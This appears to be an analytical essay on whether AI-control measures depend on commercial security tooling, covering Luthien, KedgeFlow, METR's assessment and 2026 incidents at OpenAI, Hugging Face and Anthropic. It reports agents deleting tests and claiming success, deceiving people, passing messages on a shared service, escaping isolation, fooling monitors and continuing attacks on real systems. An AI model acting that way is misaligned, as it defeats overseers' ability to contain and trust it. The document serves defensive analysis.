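Better technology may not be enough to get a separate system adopted. Chan and colleagues note that Google enlisted large companies when it introduced a protocol for agents to communicate, and that smaller developers may be unable to compete even if their infrastructure has better features. This disadvantage is greatest for protocols that several organisations have to share.

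Startups that sell to a single developer face a different barrier. Luthien (2026) is trying to turn research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if an AI is misaligned, into software that companies can install between a coding assistant and the AI model behind it. The eventual intended user is a safety-minded employee with little political influence at a frontier developer. In Luthien's fictional story about her, set in January 2027, she needs a cheap control that she can install in hours and that doesn't make the model noticeably slower or less useful.

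Luthien is starting with ordinary programmers, whose agents already misbehave in small ways. A recurring complaint in its interviews is that agents delete tests they cannot pass and then claim success. Luthien hopes that catching such failures will win users and expose faults in the software while the stakes are low. A frontier developer could then adopt software that had already worked elsewhere.

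Luthien rates its confidence in each step of this plan. It is fairly confident that it can build the software and improve it from feedback. It has medium confidence that programmers will use the software, and medium-low confidence that AI control will become established practice. It rates its confidence that the methods will adapt to more dangerous settings as "lower". Luthien raised its confidence that frontier developers will deploy control systems from "lower" in May 2025 to "medium-low" in February 2026. It still rates the final step, in which the use and development of control grow inside those companies, as "lower".

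Luthien says it wants to replace these ratings with probabilities. Suppose the four least certain steps each had an even chance, which is generous for ratings of "lower" and "medium-low". If the steps were independent and all had to succeed, the plan would work one time in sixteen. Success at one step would probably improve the odds of the next, but Luthien's own assessment still seems to imply a low overall chance.

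The evidence so far shows interest. Luthien has interviewed nine developers about the problem, guided four installations and found 65 potential users. It admits it has no data on whether people keep using the software or how well it works. It also quotes a member of Anthropic's control team saying that proven outside approaches are "easier to import than build from scratch". This is encouraging, but it is not a commitment to import anything. However, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the organisation whose control research Luthien is building on, expects the major developers to be running their own monitoring by the end of 2026.

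Luthien's current users also need different controls from the frontier developers it wants to reach. Ordinary programmers dislike false alarms and want light interventions such as warnings. A frontier developer guarding against a hostile model would tolerate more false alarms and need to block actions outright. Luthien plans to build trust with programmers and then move on to heavier controls. That could work for installation and reliability, which matter to both groups, but years of programmers' feedback might teach Luthien little about catching an agent that is trying to hide.

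Luthien's experience also suggests that controls can't always run on whatever the market provides. In August 2025 it began running its controls on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that routes requests to different AI models. Luthien found that relying so heavily on a tool made for other purposes complicated its control policies. In October it brought the critical parts back in-house and kept LiteLLM only as a library for connecting to different model providers.

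The three main sources therefore support different parts of the argument:

| Premise | Chan and colleagues | Luthien | Apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls need identity, logs, permissions and isolation | Yes, to trace agents and step in | In part: controls need a point that every request has to pass through | No position |
| The market and developers will install most of this anyway | In part: much will build on existing protocols, but the market may supply too little oversight | In part: developers are building controls, but a general-purpose gateway was a poor fit | Yes: customers will pay for access control and monitoring |
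| Early changes are cheaper | Yes, because poor designs become locked in | In a weaker form: early practice gives later users proven templates | No position |
| Developers seldom deploy tools that do not fit | For shared protocols, yes; much less for oversight layers | Yes: installation must be quick and cheap | No position |

### Which spending to count

In the earlier hypothetical comparison, an additional dollar did 200 times as much good in a field with $50 million as in one with $10 billion. Supporters of shaping the commercial base early reply that nobody is proposing to spread that dollar evenly across the larger field.

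The foundation's engineers would spend their two years not on login pages or forgotten passwords but perhaps on a single feature, such as the ability to cut off an agent together with every copy and sub-agent it has launched. If the world spends $25 million on that feature, the next dollar spent on it is worth w/25,000,000 under the logarithmic formula, compared with w/50,000,000 in the small field. If w is the same for both, a dollar spent on the feature is worth twice as much as one spent in the small field, instead of 1/200 as much.

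Returns diminish only where earlier spending has used up the best opportunities, and a vendor that spent money on login pages has not used up any opportunities to improve how operators cut off an agent's copies. Its spending may even have created some, because a cutoff feature needs an identity system to be part of and a sales team to sell it.

There are signs that this feature still needs work. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants worried about containing agents that use many connected services, since isolating one machine may not stop them. The workshop's report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention. The $25 million, however, is still an invented figure.

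The reply depends on how the problem is defined. If a narrower definition reduces the spending that counts toward the problem, 80,000 Hours requires that the problem's importance be reduced too. The multiplier w then covers only the good that this one feature would do, and if that is less than half of the small field's w, the twofold advantage disappears.

General spending may also help the feature by accident. Suppose 1% of the $10 billion goes to work that makes agents' copies easier to cut off, such as faster ways to cancel any credential. The feature then has the equivalent of about $125 million in funding, and the next dollar does two and a half times as much good in the small field as it does on the feature. Spending on the feature keeps its advantage only if less than about a quarter of 1% of the market's spending helps it by accident. That condition is hard to meet for a feature close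 to what banks already want.

A narrow definition can also be too convenient. Luthien writes that, as far as it knows, no other organisation is building open-source infrastructure for using AI control in production. In the same document, it lists two companies that flag faults in AI-written code, CodeRabbit and Qodo, which have raised $88 million and $50 million, and says that Anthropic monitors about 90% of its internal use of its coding agent. Luthien leaves the two companies out because their products review code after an agent has written it and cannot block an action beforehand. That difference is real, but a founder has an obvious interest in finding a category with no competitors. A donor could check whether more money for the neighbouring companies would have solved any of the same problem. If so, some of their spending should count in the denominator.

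### A worked comparison

The foundation cannot choose on neglectedness alone, because it also matters whether anyone will use the result. Suppose, in another hypothetical example, that the foundation can fund either of two projects at the same cost.

The first is the sabotage monitor. It has a 5% chance of being in use at a frontier developer when it matters, and would do 10 units of good there:

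0.05 × 10 = 0.50

The other project is to get the feature for cutting off an agent's copies into a standard and the products that follow it. The engineers have a 30% chance of succeeding. There is a 20% chance that the feature would have arrived without them, so their success makes a difference only 80% of the time. The feature is worth 2 units:

0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.48

The feature does a fifth as much good as the monitor, but it is more likely to reach users, so the two projects are almost equal. These estimates are too rough for a difference of 0.02 to justify choosing one over the other.

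Now suppose that the monitor works only where the feature exists, because it has to know which agents belong together before it can judge what they are doing. If the foundation funds only the monitor, it has to hope that the feature arrives anyway:

0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.10

The standards work is now worth almost five times as much as the monitor. If the foundation funds both, the chance that the feature exists rises from 20% to 44%, which is the original 20% plus the 24% that the engineers add. The total is:

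0.05 × 0.44 × 10 + 0.48 = 0.70

The monitor alone would be worth 0.10 and the standards work alone 0.48, or 0.58 in total. Together they would be worth 0.70, which is 0.12 more, because they are complements. Funding both costs twice as much, so a foundation that can afford only one should choose the standards work. If it can later afford the monitor, the monitor will add 0.22, more than double what it would be worth alone. If somebody else is already building the monitor, the standards work will add 0.60 instead of 0.48.

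The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reverse the ranking of the two projects.

| Input | Value in the example | If the monitor works without the feature, standards work wins when the input is | If the monitor needs the feature, the monitor wins when the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a developer uses the monitor | 5% | below 4.8% | above 24% |
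| Value of the monitor in use | 10 units | below 9.6 units | above 48 units |
| Chance that the standards work succeeds | 30% | above 31.25% | below 6.25% |
| Chance that the feature arrives anyway | 20% | below 16.7% | above 54.5% |
| Value of the feature | 2 units | above 2.08 units | below 0.42 units |

Tiny changes to the inputs reverse the result if the monitor can work alone, but most inputs would have to change several-fold to reverse it if the monitor needs the feature. The degree of dependence therefore matters more than a small error in any one estimate. Even partial dependence can be enough to favor the standards work. A monitor that kept half its value without the feature would be worth 0.30, and it would have to keep 95% to match the standards work.

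The comparison between the two projects is most sensitive to the chance that the feature arrives without the standards work, because that chance affects the value of both. A higher chance makes the standards work less necessary and gives the monitor more places to run. At 80%, the monitor is worth 0.40 and the standards work 0.12.

For some features, the chance that industry would build them anyway may be closer to 80% than to 20%. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) already proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to evidence such as the signature of its current code and model. Systems would recheck that identity at every critical operation, and operators could revoke it if someone compromised the agent. Biometric Update reports that NIST's ten tenets also call for revocable identities that people can trace to whoever launched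 the agent. A donor who paid engineers to argue for these general ideas would mostly be paying for something that was already coming. The chance is probably lower for details that matter only against a hostile agent, such as whether revoking one agent also revokes the copies it made at another company.

The example also leaves out possible harm. If the engineers had a 10% chance of helping to entrench a worse design that did 2 units of harm, their project's expected value would fall from 0.48 to 0.28. It would still be worth more than a monitor that needs the feature, but much less than one that doesn't.

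### Work the argument leaves out

This argument covers only features that a control on misaligned AI would use, that customers would not soon get otherwise, and whose design people can still change. Most commercial security work fails at least one of these tests. A smoother login page has nothing to do with misalignment, and vendors will build a faster fraud check anyway. The argument therefore does not support an engineer who joins an identity vendor and builds whatever sells. Apart is enthusiastic about the market, but it warns founders that investors invest for profit and advises them to take investment late so that commercial incentives do not take over.

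Even a well-chosen standard may not cover some of the agents that matter. *Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that current proposals for agent identity assume that whoever issues or vouches for an identity is willing to cooperate. That assumption fails for open-source models with no provider, for providers that want to avoid being traced, and in countries beyond a regulator's reach. The objection applies most strongly to agents on the open internet. A frontier developer issues the credentials for its internal agents and has its own reasons to want them to work, so a better standard could still help there.

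Purpose-built tools are still needed. A record of which agent launched which other agent doesn't detect sabotage, so somebody has to build a monitor that reads it. Chan and colleagues take no overall position on priorities, but they suggest that people with very limited resources might focus on infrastructure that does not need wide adoption, which would favour oversight layers over agent IDs. This suggestion would apply to a foundation that can pay only two engineers.

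## Do controls on misaligned AI depend on ordinary security tooling?

Suppose a frontier developer has installed the foundation's sabotage monitor, and it flags a change to the code that trains the developer's next model. The change weakens a safety test, and none of the staff remember asking for it. The monitor has worked, but what the staff can do next depends on other systems.

The case for shaping commercial security infrastructure holds only if controls on misaligned AI need ordinary security tools and developers get those tools from vendors instead of building their own.

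### What the staff need after an alert

The staff first have to find the agent that made the change. If several hundred agents share one credential, the records don't show which one acted, and the staff must either halt every agent or let the one that made the change keep running. They also can't look up what else it did that week. Identifying the agent may not be enough either. *Notes on the gap*, an essay comparing tests of AI control with working conditions at AI companies, argues that the developer should know which model, prompt and tool call produced each action.

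In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know which model was responsible when it announced the intrusion.

The staff will also want to know whether the agent has done this before. Engineers mostly keep logs for debugging, so they record commands and code merges but may leave out what an agent's tools sent back to it. *Notes on the gap* describes an imaginary developer in 2027 whose detailed records of agent commands cover only four hours, and whose older build system deletes its logs after a week. If an agent there had started tampering with code two months earlier, most of the evidence would be gone. Old logs are also useful beyond debugging, because a developer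 can run a better monitor over them once somebody builds one.

The essay calls such gaps control debt. A company takes on control debt when it saves time now by giving up something a later control will need. Engineers can usually fix ordinary technical debt, such as untidy code, with more work, but they can't recover a log that no system recorded.

If the agent had permission to change the training code without approval, the monitor could only report the damage afterwards. Withdrawing that permission may be hard, because colleagues will have built their routines around an agent that acts freely, and many will work more slowly once it can't. The imaginary developer used shared, long-lived credentials because issuing separate ones for each task slowed its engineers down. *Notes on the gap* also gives a real example of this pressure, Anthropic's report that running its coding agent in a sandbox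 (a sealed-off environment) cut permission requests by 84%. The sandbox also improves safety, but the essay takes the figure as a sign that approving each action had become a nuisance.

The agent must also be unable to change the logs, the monitor or the code that runs them. At the imaginary developer, an AI agent had rewritten part of the logging system a few months earlier. Agents may also need to be isolated from one another. A shared memory where agents leave notes could pass an ordinary security review if it had encryption, access limits and its own log. It would still undermine a monitor that had been tested on the assumption that agents could not communicate.

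Someone must then have the authority to stop the agent. The essay suggests that at some companies the whole procedure may be to post a message in a safety channel. If the one person who can halt a training run is on holiday, the alert may achieve nothing. A company can buy a stop switch from a vendor, but it still has to decide who may use the switch and practise using it.

### AI agents as insiders

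Companies already use most of these measures to guard against their own staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should extend its defences against human insiders to AI models in high-stakes work. The memo, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, points out that insider risk includes unintentional harm, so a misaligned agent can pose it even if nobody can say what the agent intends. But most government definitions of insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover AI agents.

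Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes security against outsiders from security against insiders. A company handles outsiders with fixed, automatic rules. For example, nothing a Facebook user types into a post should ever reveal a stranger's private messages. Its engineers need much wider access, so the company relies on people to check what they do, for instance by having a colleague review their code or a second engineer approve a dangerous command.

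In Shlegeris's experience, security staff at AI companies often expect to treat agents as outsiders and confine them to small, locked-down systems. But Shlegeris guesses that agents doing research and engineering will need the access of insiders and be as numerous as outsiders, which would combine the hard parts of handling each group.

Shlegeris is unsure about this, and some readers of the argument disagreed. They pointed out that human programmers would also work faster with full control of the production database, yet most companies don't give it to them. A company could let one agent write code and another review it, without letting either release it to customers. The more work a company can divide this way, the more it can rely on ordinary access control.

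The table shows how the main defences against human insiders might apply to agents.

| Defence against a human insider | Version for an AI agent | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before granting access | Adversarial tests in the setting where the agent will work | An agent may recognise the test and behave well |
| Monitoring activity on the network | Continuous monitoring that reports and blocks harmful actions | Agents can act faster than people can review |
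| Review by a colleague | Review by a person or another model | Copies of one model may share the same fault |
| Dismissing the offender | Cancelling the agent's credentials | Other copies of the same model keep working |
| Fear of losing a job or going to prison | No clear equivalent | The agent may have nothing comparable to lose |

Correlated behaviour could matter most in the third row. Suppose two human reviewers each have an independent 1% chance of being disloyal. The chance that both are disloyal is one in 10,000. If the reviewers are instead two copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being misaligned, and misalignment would affect every copy, the chance that both are misaligned is one in 100, so the second copy adds almost no protection.

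Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and clear procedures for withdrawing an AI's authority. The last two need records of what each agent did and permissions that someone can revoke. The recommendations do not depend on the paper's claim that the insider risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which goes too far given what many copies of one model might do together.

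### Choosing which permissions to remove

To apply least privilege to an AI agent, an organisation must work out which permissions the agent can do without. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes starting from the AI's mistakes. The organisation tests the AI on questions that resemble its real work, lists the permissions the AI would need to act on each wrong answer, and removes those that the right answer doesn't require.

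In one example, an AI assistant at an intelligence agency has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification mark. An analyst cleared only to the lower "secret" level asks for a summary. Two of the wrong answers could reveal top-secret material to the analyst. In another, the assistant would classify lines too highly without telling anyone. The right answer is to propose marks for a person to check and to leave the unmarked lines out of the summary for now.

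The organisation needs to remove only two of the assistant's ten permissions, the ones that let it write its proposed marks into the notes and draw on unmarked lines in summaries. Without them, the assistant can still do its job properly but can't carry out any of the wrong answers.

The example is hypothetical and assumes that something enforces the restrictions. The method also relies on mistakes the AI makes openly, so a misaligned AI that recognised the test could give the right answers and keep permissions it meant to abuse. The three researchers list an AI's awareness of being tested among the known weaknesses of benchmarks, and offer their method as a complement to other ways of finding dangerous permissions.

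### KedgeFlow and the hostile request

Some designs for ordinary business customers already assume that an agent may be working against the customer. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for companies whose agents manage servers and databases. It is mainly concerned with attackers who hide instructions in a document the agent reads, so it assumes the attacker controls everything the agent asks for, including the permissions it presents. The system's checks would also apply if the agent were hostile for reasons of its own.

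Suppose an agent tries to take a test server out of service. It submits the exact action and target to a separate controller, which checks them against the company's policy and signs a permission for that action alone. The agent presents the permission to a gateway, and only the gateway can obtain the credentials needed to change the server. If the agent substitutes a production database as the target, the request no longer matches the permission and the gateway refuses it. Otherwise, the gateway marks the permission as used, checks the policy again and sends the command. The permission stays used even if the reply gets lost, so the agent can't use it to try again.

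To test whether agents could use a permission twice, He and Yu made many requests compete for each one. They made 6,560 attempts to use 82 permissions, and exactly one attempt per permission succeeded. All the tests ran on a single workstation with a mock target, so they are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a real company.

The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The controller approves only what it should.
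- The agent cannot alter the controller, the gateway or the shared record of used permissions.
- The agent holds no credentials of its own for the protected system.
- Every route to that system passes through the gateway.

The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a company would have to find every forgotten login and administrative tool. The first assumption also matters a great deal. When He and Yu deliberately wrote an overly permissive policy, the system authorised a harmful action.

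When many copies of an AI are running, actions that are each permitted can cause harm together. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three servers and needs at least two. If two agents each got a valid permission to shut down a different server, together they would break the service. KedgeFlow's current version doesn't coordinate separate permissions like these. A sabotage monitor might detect the combination, but only if it had access to both agents' requests.

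KedgeFlow is a prototype of what the market might supply, so it doesn't show that customers will buy it. But it does show that guarding against misaligned AI and protecting ordinary businesses can require the same gateway. The foundation's engineers would not have to persuade a bank to worry about sabotage, because the bank already has reason to distrust an agent that reads outside documents.

### METR's assessment of four developers

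METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest source of evidence from inside frontier developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also described privately how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this information with its own tests and public research.

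METR asked whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment without human knowledge or permission, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

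This reassurance depends on functions that ordinary security tools provide. A company needs records to investigate, and it has to find a group of agents before it can shut them down. This is an inference from METR's conclusion, since METR did not compare companies with and without these functions, but it is hard to see how a company without them would be as safe as METR judged the four to be.

METR also found that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no cases of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

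The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher playing a hostile AI inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR believes the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Even a monitor that works well can therefore fail if it doesn't receive all of an agent's activity. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses, according to *Notes on the gap*.

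METR acknowledges limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information, and each could remove private details from the public report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important enough, and good relations with the companies affected its judgement of what to press for. The assessment ended in mid-March, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

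### OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026

The intruders at Hugging Face turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they were trying to find answers to their test, and attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Several ordinary safeguards were weak or missing. Agents installed software from an internal package service, and OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credential for it. That credential also let agents leave files there, and agents that should have been working separately used the service to exchange messages. The agents' isolation from the internet depended on this service, which contained previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had a monitor that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour,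 but it did not run on these evaluations.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What drew attention | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
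| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package service failed | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the evaluations and connected the two incidents the next day |

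Ordinary security monitoring produced the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack. Conventional security therefore alerted both companies, but only after agents had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned in the investigation, so the monitor may have had an easier test than it would have faced in July. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the alert of 27 June did not stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts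 that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

The two companies eventually traced the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. A better standard for agent identity might not have helped Hugging Face identify the attacker, because the agents were using other people's credentials. It could have been more useful inside OpenAI, where the company issued the credentials and could have given each job its own.

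Stopping the agents took several more days. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The agents did a lot of damage while nobody was looking for them, but a determined effort shut them down. This is consistent with METR's conclusion, although the events were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since OpenAI had started the evaluations itself.

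OpenAI is now specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent, job or test. These changes all address the requirement that security products are least able to meet on their own.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

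OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. Six had led to unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in test environments supplied by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had taken the simple precaution of properly checking the network connections before the tests began. Monitoring the logs in real time would also have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

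The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without transcripts of the old runs, Anthropic might never have discovered the incidents.

An ordinary safeguard outside Anthropic limited one of the incidents. A model published a malicious package on a public software index, and the package ran on 15 real systems. The index's own security systems removed it after about an hour, before Anthropic knew anything had gone wrong.

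Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That is a fair description of how the incidents began, but less so of what followed. The oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that a system was real. Another, Mythos 5, suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it was not. Only the newest, a research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

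### Safeguards that need little of this base

That difference between models supports an objection to the premise. If developers could train every model to stop as the newest one did, they would rely much less on permissions and logs. Alignment training changes what a model tries to do, so it doesn't require a separate credential for each agent. Researchers who study a model's internals can also do much of their work without commercial security products.

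OpenAI's investigation offers some support for this objection. OpenAI created a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the hacking evaluation, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The design of the evaluation mattered too. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

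A hundredfold reduction in attempts to break out can still leave a serious problem when there are many agents. If 10,000 runs would have produced 100 attempts, one would remain. During the July incident, agents shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help many others. But some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data. Training that made refusal more common would have reduced the harm, even if it had not worked on every agent.

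Developers also need evidence that the training has worked. Anthropic warns that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they can't be used to establish that newer models behave better. OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs to find the behaviours it now trains against. Alignment work therefore benefits from good logs, but a developer can keep these itself without buying an audit product. If a tool for studying model internals detected deception in a working agent, staff would again have to identify that agent and stop it.

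*Notes on the gap* names two situations in which control debt would matter less. Developers might get good evidence that models capable of serious sabotage don't plan against them, in which case the controls could be less rigorous. Or AI might become uncontrollable so quickly that companies have no useful period in which to run powerful models under control, and the controls would come too late.

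### Poor operation or missing products

The other objection is that the companies already had what they needed and used it badly. The best example is OpenAI's shared credential, which the company removed from new research jobs within about a day of the alert of 5 July, so it already had the technology to do so. It also had a reasoning monitor but had not switched it on for these evaluations. The security alert of 27 June worked, but people decided not to stop the run. Anthropic's problem began with a misunderstanding between two companies. Two engineers working on an identity standard could have done little about most of these failures.

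But better operation alone would not have been enough. OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the package service. On 8 July, the day after it resumed the evaluations, agents regained access to the internet through flaws it had not known about. The service was third-party software that OpenAI ran on its own systems. In this case at least, a frontier developer's containment depended on a commercial product that was not secure enough.

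OpenAI later ended this dependence by removing the service from that research environment. It is designing a new security architecture with several independent layers of isolation, on the assumption that agents may break through any one of them. A company with OpenAI's resources can replace a commercial component when it has a strong enough reason, but a smaller developer might have to wait for the vendor to fix it.

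*Notes on the gap* also acknowledges that companies may build some of the necessary infrastructure anyway, for debugging, performance and ordinary security. If they do, controls will depend on that infrastructure, but a donor won't have to pay for it.

These cases suggest changing two assumptions in the earlier comparison between the sabotage monitor and the feature for cutting off an agent's copies. One version assumed that the monitor would be worthless without the feature. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that a monitor with good coverage could catch a great deal by reading one agent's reasoning, so the monitor might keep about half its value. On the earlier figures, the monitor would still rank below the standards work.

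The other assumption was that the feature had only a 20% chance of arriving without the foundation's help. OpenAI's plans for halting whole groups of agents suggest that the chance may be higher inside frontier developers. If the chance were 80%, a monitor that kept half its value without the feature would be worth 0.45, and the standards work would be worth 0.12. The numbers are still invented, but the monitor can be worth more than the standards work even though it works better with the feature.

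## Is the commercial base strong enough to build on?

Those figures are based on the assumption that the feature works once a developer has it. But vendors build for ordinary customers, and a product that serves them well could still fail against a more determined opponent than those customers usually face.

The two opponents that matter here are a capable misaligned agent inside a frontier developer and a hostile state. The agent already has credentials, can try many times and may have many copies running. The state has money, patience and people who can get near the machines. RAND's top security level, SL5, is a demanding standard for defenses against the state.

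### Where the identity figures come from

People who buy identity products mostly worry about credential theft, and the products are getting better at preventing it. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens that work only with a fresh signature from a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. This protection doesn't stop a misaligned agent, because the agent rightfully holds the key. Identity can still help staff trace and stop such an agent, but only if each agent has its own credential.

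The best-known evidence that most organisations don't treat agents as separate identities comes from Otsuka and colleagues' April 2026 review. It reports that 21.9% do, and that 45.6% use shared keys. The review takes both figures from a report by Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing agents. According to Shadow AI Watch, a site that tracks unapproved AI use in companies, the report combines answers from 919 participants with a separate survey of 750 executives.

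The two figures also seem to measure different things. Shadow AI Watch describes the 45.6% as the share of teams that use shared keys when agents log in to one another, which a team could do even if every agent had its own identity. But the review treats the figures as parts of one total, presenting shared keys and borrowed human logins as what "the remainder" outside the 21.9% use.

A third figure is even less certain. Gravitee's press release says that 47% of agents are not actively monitored or secured, while the review cites Gravitee's report as saying that 47.1% are. Unless these come from different samples, one of them is reversed. Either way, about half of agents are not actively monitored or secured. The press release describes these agents as at risk of "going rogue", but it uses that phrase for ordinary mistakes such as wrong decisions and exposed data, so its warning is little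 evidence of misalignment.

Other surveys also indicate that companies are unprepared. In Okta's *Survey*, only 27% of IT leaders agreed that their current identity systems were fully equipped to govern AI agents at scale. A Cloud Security Alliance survey for the identity vendor Strata found that 18% of respondents were highly confident that their systems could manage agent identities. Okta and Strata both sell identity products, which weakens this evidence. Better evidence comes from organizations that don't sell identity products. NIST says that people commonly give agents their own passwords, and OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credential before the Hugging Face incident.

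### Agents that create other agents

The usual login standards fit agents badly, even for a company that wants to do better. Suppose the bank's engineer asks an agent to restore the missing postcodes. The agent starts a second agent to look for a backup, and the second starts a third to search an archive that another company runs.

OAuth was designed for a simpler case, in which a person clicks "approve" and one application gets access to one service. SAML, an older standard for workplace logins, relies on a person's browser session. When the third agent contacts the archive, there is no browser, and the engineer may have gone home. The bank could let the agent reuse the engineer's token or give all its agents one broad key, but either way the archive would have no record of which agent acted for whom.

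Newer additions to OAuth solve part of this problem. One issues a token that names the engineer and the agent separately, which works well for the first agent. Another sends an approval request to the engineer's phone, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people can keep up with the number of requests agents would generate.

The third agent needs a token that carries the whole chain of delegation in a form the archive can check, and a shared vocabulary for permissions. Neither is widely used yet. Without a shared vocabulary, if the second agent has permission for "data support" and the third asks to "read customer records", the archive can't tell automatically whether the third agent's permission is narrower, as it should be. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force addresses the chain of delegation, but when the review appeared, the draft's security section still contained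 only a note to write it.

A frontier developer has an easier task within its own systems because it issues all the credentials and can choose one token format and one vocabulary. Otsuka and colleagues rate the certificates that identify running programs as ready for production, and report that the payments company Block already uses them with OAuth. Copies are harder to handle because hundreds of instances of an agent can present the same credential. Tying the credential to particular hardware makes this more difficult but does not prevent it.

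The review concludes that the gaps in agent identity are structural and that engineering alone won't close them. That is persuasive for intent, since no credential can establish why an agent is acting. It is less persuasive for delegation, because there the review itself suggests better protocols and signing schemes, and the foundation's two engineers could do that work.

### Eight months without an unauthorised write

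Access control, which employers buy with their own staff in mind, can also work well for agents. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft uses to run network equipment in hundreds of data centres. The system governed more than 20 agents over eight months, and the researchers report that no agent made a change without permission.

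The system checks each request at five levels. For example, an agent might be allowed to use a network-mapping service only to look up devices in certain data centres while an incident is open. The agent also acts on behalf of a particular person and can never do more than that person could. Each decision took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% took no more than 8.1 milliseconds. The system blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations. These results should ease worries that strict permissions will slow agents down.

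The absence of unauthorised writes is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents could not write to the most important systems. When an agent flagged a device for a change, it passed the job to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people had already written and tested. This design is sensible for a data centre with familiar faults, but it would be much harder to use at a frontier developer, where the agents' main job is often to write new code.

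The agents were also not trying to cause harm, as far as anyone knows. The researchers say that agents often asked for tools outside their remit because they imagined abilities they did not have. An agent that was trying to cause harm would look for requests that the policy allowed by mistake, and the system would count the resulting changes as authorised. The study is also Microsoft staff's account of their own system. Its abstract reports thousands of operations a day, but its results table gives 450 for the agents. The larger number may include the playbooks.

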